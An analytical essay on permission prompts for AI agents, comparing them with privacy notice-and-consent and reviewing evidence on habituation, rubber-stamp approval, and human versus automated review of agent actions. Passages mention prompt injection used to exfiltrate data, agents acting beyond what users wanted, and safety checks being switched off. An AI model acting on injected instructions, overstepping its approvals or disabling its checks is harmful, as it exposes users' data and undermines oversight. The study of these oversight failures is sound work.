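Each request is reasonable, and a sensible person might approve all ten. But by the end the agent has her address, the dates her flat will be empty, where the key is, and a full picture of her finances. She never decided to put all of that in one place. This is Solove's problem of aggregation, except that it happens in one afternoon instead of over a decade.

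The last of the ten requests, to email the hotel, looks the most trivial but may be the most dangerous. If one of the hotel websites contained a prompt injection, the attacker could use the email to get the information out. If the agent had asked to send the same email before it had read anything, her approval would have put almost nothing at risk. The risk of an approval therefore depends heavily on the approvals before it, and a prompt that shows only the current action leaves the user to remember the rest.

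The problem of assessing harm also arises here. When she let the agent view her bank account, neither she nor the developer could have known that it would later write to a hotel, because the agent had not yet proposed that step. A privacy policy describes intended uses in advance, however vaguely, whereas the agent decides on each use as it goes, partly in response to what it finds. She could have avoided the risk by refusing the request and typing in a budget herself, but she would have had to guess at the later steps to see that this was worth the trouble.

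Solove's point about scale applies less neatly to AI agents. At Kiro's rate of 15.8%, an agent that made 200 tool calls in a working day would ask for permission about 32 times. McDonald and Cranor's estimate works out to about four privacy policies a day, but those would take 40 minutes to read, while 32 prompts at 15 seconds each would take eight. Prompts are harder in another way, because each one interrupts whatever the user was doing, and judging it properly may mean recalling what they have already allowed.

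### Where agents deserve more trust than data collectors

Organisations often collect data for their own purposes, such as advertising. An agent asks for access to finish a job the user has given it, and the developer may lose a customer if the agent deletes the user's photographs. Users therefore have better reason to approve an agent's request than an advertiser's. But the developer's interests still aren't the same as the user's. The developer may want to keep the data that pass through its systems, and it can cite the user's approval when an action goes wrong. The philosopher Daniel Susser makes a similar complaint about privacy policies in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019). He suggests that "notice-and-waiver" would be a more accurate name for notice-and-consent, because its point is less to help users than to shield companies from liability.

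Users also tend to lose less by refusing an agent's request. One of the objections to notice and consent that Susser collects is that the choice is usually all or nothing. Grandparents who reject a social network's privacy policy may lose access to pictures of their grandchildren, which many of them would find unacceptable. A user who denies an agent one action can usually keep using the agent, and it may find another way to do the task, though that may require a new permission request.

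Users can ask an agent why it needs something, which they cannot do with a privacy policy. The answer may well settle the matter if they can check it, for instance by looking up whether the airline requires a passport number. It is less useful when they have to take it on trust, because the model that proposed the action also produces the explanation. If the model has misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably rest on the same misunderstanding.

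Many of an agent's mistakes are easy to see and undo. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, a test may fail, and the programmer can restore the earlier version. Users then get some of the feedback that people who give away data lack. But they can't take back an email the agent has sent or recover the money it spent on a non-refundable ticket. Visible results can also mislead. The woman going to Lisbon can check that her flight is on the right day, but she can't tell from a correct booking whether the agent also sent her passport details somewhere else.

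The problem of scale is also easier to solve for AI agents. In Solove's comparison, each teacher assigns a reasonable amount of work without regard to the others, and no website can reduce how many other websites ask for consent. An agent's developer controls every request its product makes, so it can measure the total and reduce it. This is less true for people who use agents from several companies.

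### Where agents make the problem worse

Agents ask for permission far more often than websites do, and their requests build on one another within minutes, as in the Lisbon example. Accepting one shop's privacy policy, by contrast, has little effect on the next shop's terms.

An agent also chooses its steps as it works. Solove worried that companies would find new uses for old data, but a company's plans usually change over months, and someone at the company decides on the changes. An agent may change its approach because of one error message, and nobody may know until it asks for something new. A user who approves an early step does so before the later steps have been decided.

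The model that proposes an action may also write the request for permission. Suppose an agent assumes that a folder called "old" is no longer needed and asks to "remove unused files", but the folder holds the user's only copies of some family photographs. The request accurately reflects the agent's mistaken belief, so even a careful user will approve it. An attacker who has planted instructions may also be able to influence the wording. The software can show the exact command beside the description, but many users cannot read commands. This is Solove's trade-off again, between a notice that people understand and one that contains enough information.

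Finally, an agent's user often makes decisions for other people. The woman gave the agent access to her emails, including some from friends who never agreed to let it read them, and the message to the neighbour concerns the neighbour's time. Solove discussed social costs fairly abstractly, but here the other people are identifiable and could object.

How far the warning applies therefore depends on the agent's work. It applies least to a coding agent in a project folder with backups and good tests, where mistakes show up quickly and the programmer can reverse them. It applies fully to an agent that runs errands across someone's email, bank account and messages. There, the harm comes from the agent's combined access to these services. Much of that harm is irreversible, and a successful result can hide it.

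### Conditions for sound consent

Solove's argument is about requests in general, but some requests are much easier to answer well than others. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Richards and Hartzog set out three conditions under which digital consent is most valid. People should have to choose infrequently, they should find the potential harms vivid and easy to imagine, and they should have reason to choose consciously and seriously. The further a request falls from these conditions, the more suspect the consent. Richards and Hartzog would keep consent in the law, but they think the law has relied on it too heavily, in settings that fall well short of the "knowing and voluntary" agreement the law claims to require.

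A request to spend $700 on a non-refundable flight meets all three conditions fairly well. Most people buy flights only occasionally, they can easily picture losing the money, and the money is their own. A request to read a calendar is rare enough for many users, but the harm is harder to imagine. A coding agent's request to run a forty-line script may fail all three conditions. It comes after a dozen similar requests, its effects are obscure to anyone who doesn't read the script, and approving it is the quickest way to get on with the work.

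The condition about incentives is less simple than it seems. Users of agents have more at stake than people who accept a website's cookies, since a bad command may destroy their own work. But stopping to think takes time at every request, while any one request is unlikely to cause a loss. At work, the person who clicks "Allow" may also be risking an employer's systems or customers' data, and a manager who wants the job finished quickly gives them little reason to read slowly.

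Developers may find it hard to meet all the conditions at once. They could replace the ten requests for the Lisbon trip with a single request for access to the woman's accounts until she has made her bookings. She would then choose only once, but she would find it harder to imagine what might go wrong. If developers instead kept prompts only for harms that are easy to picture, the agent would ask her about the card payment but probably not about the email to the hotel.

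Richards and Hartzog prefer to rely less on consent. They favour mechanisms that account for the unequal power of companies and customers and give people grounds for trust, so that fewer situations need consent.

### Keeping notice without consent

Susser accepts most of the case against consent but thinks the critics are wrong to give up on notices as well. They assume that notices exist to support consent, and conclude that notices are useless once consent has failed. Susser argues that consent requires an unusually deep understanding of the decision, because someone who consents usually gives up rights and takes responsibility for what follows. A rough understanding is enough for many other purposes.

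A customer who reads in a notice that a cloud storage service sends documents to third parties can ask which documents and why. A political activist can use notices to decide what to withhold from a service or where to give false information. People also need to know that an automated system has made a decision about them before they can challenge the decision. Regulators and campaign groups can read notices on everyone's behalf.

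Writing a privacy notice can benefit customers even if they never read it. Susser cites Peter Swire's study of financial institutions that had to issue privacy notices under the American law of 1999. To write them, many institutions had to find out, often for the first time, how data moved between their own departments and to outside firms. Many discovered practices that they then decided to change.

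The idea applies well to agents. Instead of asking to read the woman's calendar, the agent's software could record that the agent had read it and show her the entry without stopping the work. She would not have to decide anything, and the developer could not treat her silence as a waiver. Experts can also examine a log, which they can't do with a prompt that appears once to one person. Michael and Roesner, for example, used a browser's log to check Claude's account of the email draft it had created without asking.

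But Susser offers notice as a supplement to firm legal limits on what companies may do, and assumes that those limits already protect people from clear harms. A log likewise needs to be backed by limits on what an agent may do. A user can learn from a log that an agent has emptied an account, but only a limit on payments would have prevented it. Susser also warns that some people assume a site protects their privacy just because it has a privacy policy, and that bringing notices back could give powerful companies moral cover. A detailed log that nobody opens could give users the same unjustified reassurance.

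Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, want to repair consent. They propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", which would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms. They consider this practical because companies already test their own staff in online ethics training. The standard could be demanding, since most parents in Ma and colleagues' experiment failed their quiz at the first attempt. Nobody would take a quiz 32 times a day, but a test might be reasonable once, when someone first connects an agent to a bank account, which is also the kind of rare and weighty decision that Richards and Hartzog's conditions favour.

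### Uncertainty as an explanation

Some economists and commentators conclude from people's behaviour that people don't care much about privacy. Solove describes an experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch in which people could buy a DVD from one of two online stores. One charged a euro less but required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Although 95% of the participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them chose the cheaper store. Researchers call this gap between attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox.

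Solove denies that the privacy paradox is a real paradox. When people decide whether to give one shop a few facts, they are judging a particular risk, and their decision reveals little about how much they value privacy in general. He also thinks people may reasonably give up on managing their privacy when they can't hope to succeed. Similarly, a programmer who approves every command an AI agent proposes may care a great deal about their files but doubt that reading the next prompt will protect them.

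Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, tested two explanations of the paradox in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026). One is temptation, in which people give too much weight to an immediate reward and later regret it. The other is uncertainty, in which people don't know what will happen to their data and so have no firm basis for refusing. The explanations predict that people who know they will be tempted will want to commit themselves in advance, as a dieter might by keeping no biscuits in the house, while people who are uncertain will want to keep their options open until they learn more.

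Cofone ran an online field experiment that put prices on commitment and on flexibility in decisions about disclosing information, and flexibility proved more popular. Cofone concludes that people respond sensibly to a lack of information, and that the main problem is the conditions in which they have to choose. Regulators should use default settings and nudges to correct people's behaviour if temptation drives these decisions, but if the cause is uncertainty, they should require companies to be clearer about what they do with data and let people revise their decisions as they learn more. Cofone sees the European right to have personal data erased (the "right to be forgotten") as one way to do this.

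The experiment does not rule out temptation, because people who give in to it without expecting to would see no point in committing themselves and would also prefer flexibility. But Cofone's explanation fits well with Solove's structural problems, since he and Solove both trace poor decisions to what people cannot know. They differ over how much additional information would help. Solove expects that notices will always leave out most of what matters, because nobody knows how companies will combine data in future. Cofone's answer is to let people change their minds once they find out more.

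For agents, some of the uncertainty is easier to remove. Before a command deletes anything, software can often list the files the command would delete, or run it on a copy. Developers can also let users undo an action or withdraw an agent's access. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, it did not let users withdraw access for an existing session. These measures would help the programmer with the build folder a lot, but they would do less for the woman going to Lisbon, who could see exactly what each request covered and still not know what the agent would do next.

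## Why repeated requests get less attention

Even people who could judge a request well may press "Allow" without judging it, which is called rubber-stamp approval. The programmer facing an agent's twentieth request of the morning might do this for any of four reasons.

One explanation is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. The programmer sees the prompt but barely takes it in, because it looks like the other nineteen prompts. Or they may read it and assume the command is safe because the others were, a belief about risk that could change quickly if a command deleted a folder. They may also suspect that the command needs checking but not want to lose their train of thought.

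The fourth reason is a habit people learned long ago from cookie banners, of clicking the button that dismisses them. An agent's request looks much like a cookie banner because it also blocks a person's work with a box and two buttons. Someone with this habit may approve even an agent's first request without reading it. The four causes usually occur together, and few studies separate them completely.

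### When reading a request pays

Reading takes time, so it is not always worth doing. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *d* the chance that reading it reveals the harm, *L* the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of reading. On average, reading saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a programmer's agent makes one harmful request in every 500. By reading carefully, the programmer would spot the harm 60% of the time, and a harmful action costs $50 to put right. The expected benefit of reading one request is 1/500 × 0.6 × $50, or 6 cents. If reading takes 15 seconds and the programmer's time is worth $40 an hour, it costs about 17 cents. Over 500 requests, the programmer would spend about $83 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $30, so approving everything unread is cheaper in this case.

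If a harmful action would cost $500 instead, the expected benefit of reading rises to 60 cents, so reading is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is a loss of about $139.

When one agent makes both kinds of request and the prompts look the same, the programmer can't read only the serious ones, because telling them apart requires reading them all. If one request in ten has $500 at stake and the rest have $50, the average benefit of reading is 11.4 cents per request, which is still less than the cost.

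| | $50 at stake | $500 at stake | One in ten at $500, prompts identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of reading | 6 cents | 60 cents | 11.4 cents |
| Cost of reading | 17 cents | 17 cents | 17 cents |
| Cheaper policy | Approve unread | Read | Approve unread |

So the programmer skips every prompt, including the ones worth reading. In a run of 100 requests, reading only the ten serious ones would cost $1.67 and save $6, while reading all 100 would cost $16.67 and save $11.40. About one request in five would have to be serious for reading them all to save as much as it cost.

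*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) argues that human attention is scarce, and that each false alarm or needless request leaves less of it for every other request. In the example, people don't read the ten serious prompts because they also get ninety minor ones. A developer who adds another prompt is barely affected by this loss of attention, and so has little reason to hold back.

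The result also depends heavily on *d*, the chance that reading will reveal the harm. For a user who cannot read shell commands, *d* may be close to zero, which makes reading a waste of time at almost any stakes. The estimate of 15 seconds may also be too low. A reflex click hardly disturbs a programmer's concentration, but working out what a command does may break it completely. If regaining it takes another minute, the cost rises to 83 cents, and reading is no longer worthwhile even with $500 at stake.

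The model assumes that people know the risks, which they mostly don't. They judge *p* from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If the true risk is 1 in 500, about 67% of users would see nothing go wrong in their first 200 requests. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also raise *p* after the user has stopped reading the requests.

### How attention declines

In the model, skipping a prompt is a decision, but people also lose attention without deciding to. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a kind of learning. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental picture of it. When a similar warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with that picture. If the two match, the person relies on the picture and looks less closely at the screen.

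People who have seen a request many times can miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people dealt with the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession. When the researchers then changed its message, only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change by two thirds.

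Vance and colleagues object that such experiments pack an unrealistic number of warnings into one short session, so they ran two experiments to study habituation over longer periods. Their objection is fair for ordinary computer security but weaker for AI agents, which may well ask for permission many times an hour.

In the first study, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. They rated the severity of 160 security warnings, and the other images showed ordinary software. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, with more than half of the drop between the first and second days. Activity in the brain regions that process images also declined as the same warnings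 reappeared within a session. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and on the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

Psychologists dispute whether each decision uses up some of a limited supply of self-control, so that someone who has run low takes the easiest option. People often explain consent fatigue as this kind of loss of willpower, but when many laboratories have tried together to reproduce the effect, they have found it to be very small or absent.

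The scanner experiment let Vance and colleagues separate habituation from tiredness. Every day, they mixed 20 pictures of software that the participants had never seen at random with the repeated images. Tired participants would have responded less to both kinds of picture, so comparing the two showed the effect of repetition separately. The term "consent fatigue" is therefore somewhat misleading. A break might help a tired programmer, but it would do much less for one who has seen the same prompt 500 times. A fall in catch rate (the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops) over a long agent session could come from either tiredness or habituation.

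The second experiment tested whether people also make worse decisions. For three working weeks, 102 students chose apps for their own Android phones from an online store that the researchers had built but said belonged to someone else. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. In about a third of cases, the list included one of four alarming permissions, such as charging the user's credit card or deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions. The researchers had told them to reject any app with one of these permissions, and that they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many such apps.

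At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always had the same design rejected only 55%. The average student had seen about 71 warnings by then, fewer than five per weekday. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning of this design reduced the odds of a refusal by just under 3%. Over 71 warnings, the odds fall from about eight to one to slightly better than even. An agent that asked 32 times a day, as in the earlier estimate based on Kiro's figures, would reach 71 requests on its third day.

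The students still cared about the risks, rating their concern about the four permissions at an average of 6 out of 7 in a survey at the end. They may have given in because they had learned that doing so caused no harm, since the apps were in fact safe, or because refusing an app meant finding another. But both explanations apply equally to a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and that group still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. Habituation is therefore the most likely explanation for the 21-point difference between the groups. Any of these causes could explain the 11-point decline in the second group.

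### Warnings that people heed

If repetition were the whole story, people would click through every familiar warning, and they don't. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million security warnings that users of Chrome and Firefox saw during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning took the place of the page the user had asked for, and the user could either leave or click through to the site. The share of warnings that users clicked through varied widely:

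| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake set up to steal passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found far fewer users turning back, but Akhawe and Felt point out that many of those studies tested designs that browsers had since replaced, and that the laboratory setting affected the results. In one study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Both reasons, a belief that nothing bad will happen and a reluctance to be held up, are among the other causes of rubber-stamp approval.

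The malware and phishing warnings stood out because they were almost always right. Browsers showed them only for sites on a list maintained by Google that had very few mistakes, so *p* in the model was close to 1. With the other numbers from the example, reading such a warning is worthwhile whenever the loss would be more than about 28 cents. Leaving was also easy for many users, who could look for the same thing on another site.

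Certificate warnings are much less reliable. A failed check may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner has set up the server badly, and the browser usually cannot distinguish the two. Previous research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off false warnings. People who have seen several false warnings have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

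The number of warnings does not seem to explain the difference. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings during the study showed an average of 2.8, and those that showed any certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7 of them. The gap is small, yet Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings three times as often as malware warnings. The averages exclude warnings from earlier years, and a few users may have seen far more than the average. But the figures suggest that a history of false alarms reduces attention more than repetition alone does.

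Chrome's malware warnings provide some further evidence that people's response to a warning depends on whether they believe it. The share of people who clicked through the warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt think the rate varied because Chrome also blocked well-known sites that had accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source. Users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning.

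There were also signs of fatigue. The most common certificate problem in Chrome was an issuer that the browser did not recognise. This problem caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of these, typically within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused another 17.6%. Users clicked through 57.4% of those and took a second longer. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but they also suggest another explanation. A certificate usually expires on a site that worked normally before, so the warning surprises users, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

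The large gap between the browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on each visit, so Chrome users may have become more used to the warning. But Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, including PayPal, where they would probably have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this restriction could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

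The malware warnings are somewhat encouraging for developers of agents, since they show that people will interrupt what they are doing for a warning they have reason to believe. However, most permission prompts do not give people such a reason. An agent that asks before every file edit asks mainly about harmless edits, so its users learn to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

### Reflexes from other dialogs

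People bring habits from older products to a new one, so it does not start with their full attention. *Trained to accept?* (2010) reports a field experiment in which Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Some versions asked politely, and some had buttons worded to make clear that the decision was voluntary. Both features made users less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology suggested that politeness would make them more willing to agree.

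Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to people's familiarity with software licence agreements, which appear before a program will run and leave little choice but to accept. The more a request looked like one of these agreements, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. A polite request did not fit the pattern, so some people stopped to consider it. To tell considered answers from reflexive ones, the researchers looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help.

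The result is striking because people who use a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most. But the link to licence agreements is an inference, since Böhme and Köpsell varied how the request looked, not how many licence agreements people had accepted before.

*The Fog of Warnings* tests the same idea more directly, with two field experiments and one that used brain scans. It finds that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings that look similar or that people respond to in a similar way. Because this happens unconsciously, it can affect even people who know the difference between a notification and a warning. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day. Even someone who rarely sees a security warning may therefore have stopped paying attention to things that look like one.

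People can also repeat their answer to an earlier request. In a laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, participants remembered how they had responded to earlier browser warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

Cookie banners are the most familiar source of such habits in Europe. According to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), more than 60% of popular European websites displayed them after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Users quickly grew tired of them, and some installed browser extensions to block them. The researchers tested different banners for four months on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower part of the screen, and highlighting an option strongly affected which one they chose. Neither position nor highlighting changes how the shop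 uses data, so a response that depends on them is weak evidence that the visitor made a decision about their privacy.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe a "click fatigue" in which people receive so many consent requests that they stop reading them. The passage was already in the 2018 version, according to Global Compliance News (2020), a legal news site. The guidelines leave the solution to the organisations that collect the data, which must "develop ways to tackle this issue" (quoted by Usercentrics, a company that sells consent software).

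This is an odd place to put the duty, because a shop that asks less often loses some chances to obtain consent, while most of the attention it saves goes to other websites' banners. The same incentive problem leads developers to add too many prompts, but here it is spread over thousands of companies.

### Asking at installation or at every use

Phone makers had to decide when to ask for permission long before the developers of AI agents did. In 2012, Android asked once, just before installation, by showing a list of everything the app would be able to do. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed, although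 Android displayed the list whenever they installed an app.

Understanding was poor as well. Each survey respondent answered three questions, drawn from a set of 11, about what a permission allowed an app to do. Only 3% got all three right. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when the permissions had made them cancel an installation.

Felt and colleagues measured attention at one point in time, so their figures cannot show that it had declined. People who have never noticed a permission list have not grown tired of it. They more likely miss it because they want to get on with installing the app and are in the habit of pressing whatever button comes next.

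Asking when an app uses a permission, as agents do, makes the purpose clearer but greatly increases the number of requests. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how many there would be by giving 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million attempts by apps to use something that Android protects with a permission.

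An earlier proposal would have required confirmation for only 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for location, text messages and browser history. Apps still obtained this data about 5,111 times per person per day, or 213 times an hour. Someone who spent five seconds on each request would need seven hours a day.

At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed the participants screenshots taken at the time of 423 requests and asked whether they would have blocked each one. Participants would have blocked 35% of the requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they would have blocked, they did not think the app needed the data for what it was doing. One participant could not see why a particular app would have anything to do with text messages.

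The phone users faced a different problem from the programmer's. People skip the example agent's prompts because harmful requests are rare. On the phones, more than a third of the requests were unwanted, but there were thousands a day and each disclosure usually did little damage by itself. Nobody could have answered them all carefully, so prompting for each one would probably have led people to approve sharing data they wanted to protect.

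Asking only the first time an app wants a kind of data, as Apple's iPhones did, greatly reduces the number of prompts. But later uses may not resemble the first. In the study, three quarters of apps' requests for data came when the person had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Someone might let a weather app check their location while they look at the forecast, without realising that it can also check while they sleep. Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that phones would need to predict which requests a person would object to, and ask only about those.

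## How people respond to AI agents' permission prompts

Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, and at 97% in August. The company thinks rates this high suggest that many users click "Allow" by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to determine the cause.

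### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate shows how often people refuse requests, but not whether they refuse the right ones. Suppose three users each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of which they should refuse. A perfectly attentive user refuses those ten and approves 99%. A user who approves everything unread approves 100%. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97%, the same as the Claude Code figure, but will usually approve all ten harmful requests.

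A plausible guess is that one permission prompt in 100 should be refused. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who refused every irreversible action and nothing else would approve 99.2% of actions. The estimate covers all tool calls, not just those that led to a prompt, and Claude classified them.

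OpenAI's figures for automated review in Codex also show that a reviewer can approve almost everything and still have a high catch rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of use inside the company in which the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. In a separate test, it stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far.

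Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, 13 times the rate at which they refuse individual actions, so they don't simply accept whatever the agent proposes. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, likewise found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their instructions, mostly by asking for corrections once it had finished.

The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure inattention, though, because a plan is partly a matter of taste, and changing it early can save hours of work. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Still, plans come closer to Richards and Hartzog's conditions for sound consent, since users see them less often than prompts for single actions and can picture what a bad plan would lead to.

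### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out whether people refuse the right requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which one permission prompt, partway through each session, showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

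The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

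In this experiment, asking the user added very little protection, although one argument for asking is that an attacker then has to deceive both a person and a model. If the testers and the software had each been able to block commands, they would have stopped 943, six more than the software alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the software missed, which is below their rate for the whole set.

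The human catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. The testers' odds of catching the dangerous command fell by about three quarters. The rate of decline that Vance and colleagues estimated for app warnings would produce almost the same drop over 50 warnings. The match is rough, because Anthropic's two figures each cover a range of prompts and the students in the earlier study saw their warnings over three weeks. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may simply have been the fastest clickers.

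However, repetition within the session can't explain most of the approvals. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have picked up the habit of clicking "Allow" from other software, or wanted to finish the job. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Anthropic describes them as professional testers but doesn't say how well they could read shell commands.

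The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and none of their own files were at risk. Participants in an earlier study gave feeling safe in the laboratory as one reason for clicking through browser warnings. Programmers would probably do better than 13.6% if an agent proposed to delete work of their own, but how much better is unknown. The rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the software's.

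Anthropic published the experiment to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result. The experiment also tested only plainly dangerous commands. An earlier version of the automated review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured what testers typically did, not what a careful person could do.

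The comparison also leaves out needless refusals, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. This omission is less of a concern because the earlier version of the software blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff.

Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the announcement on his blog, accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He noted that the software still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

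Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

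Unlike the paid testers, these users had real work at stake, but they also chose their own settings. People who work on live databases may be more likely to keep manual approval on, and any mistake they miss will be rated as more serious. Without knowing what the two groups were working on, it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the reviewer.

### Switching the prompts off

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

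Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, but many are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because an agent that can run Python can write a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. About 48% of users had in effect approved everything in advance if the percentages are of all users, and about 24% if they are only of those with rules.

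In the same data, 62% of users had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff, who presumably know the risks better than most. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the safety checks turned off. Others switched to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts.

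Turning off prompts, unlike rubber-stamping them, can be a considered decision. Someone running an agent on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it risks little by letting it work undisturbed. In the earlier example of the programmer whose harmful requests cost $50 each, approving everything was the cheaper policy. The figures don't distinguish people who have thought about this from people who just wanted the prompts to stop. A standing rule stays in force when the work changes, so a choice sensible for a toy project may later apply to an employer's code.

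Experienced users turn the prompts off more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next).

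Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, since the most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has less to do with catching dangerous actions. People who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse the next one. Watching works only for mistakes that unfold slowly. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it.

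### What developers say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell automated review as part of their products, so evidence from outside these companies is valuable. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests:

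| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. The answers also varied with the question, as 70.1% said they paid close attention when asked about permissions in general. Studies of privacy policies give further reason to doubt such self-reports. Far more of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's older participants skipped the policy than said they usually did.

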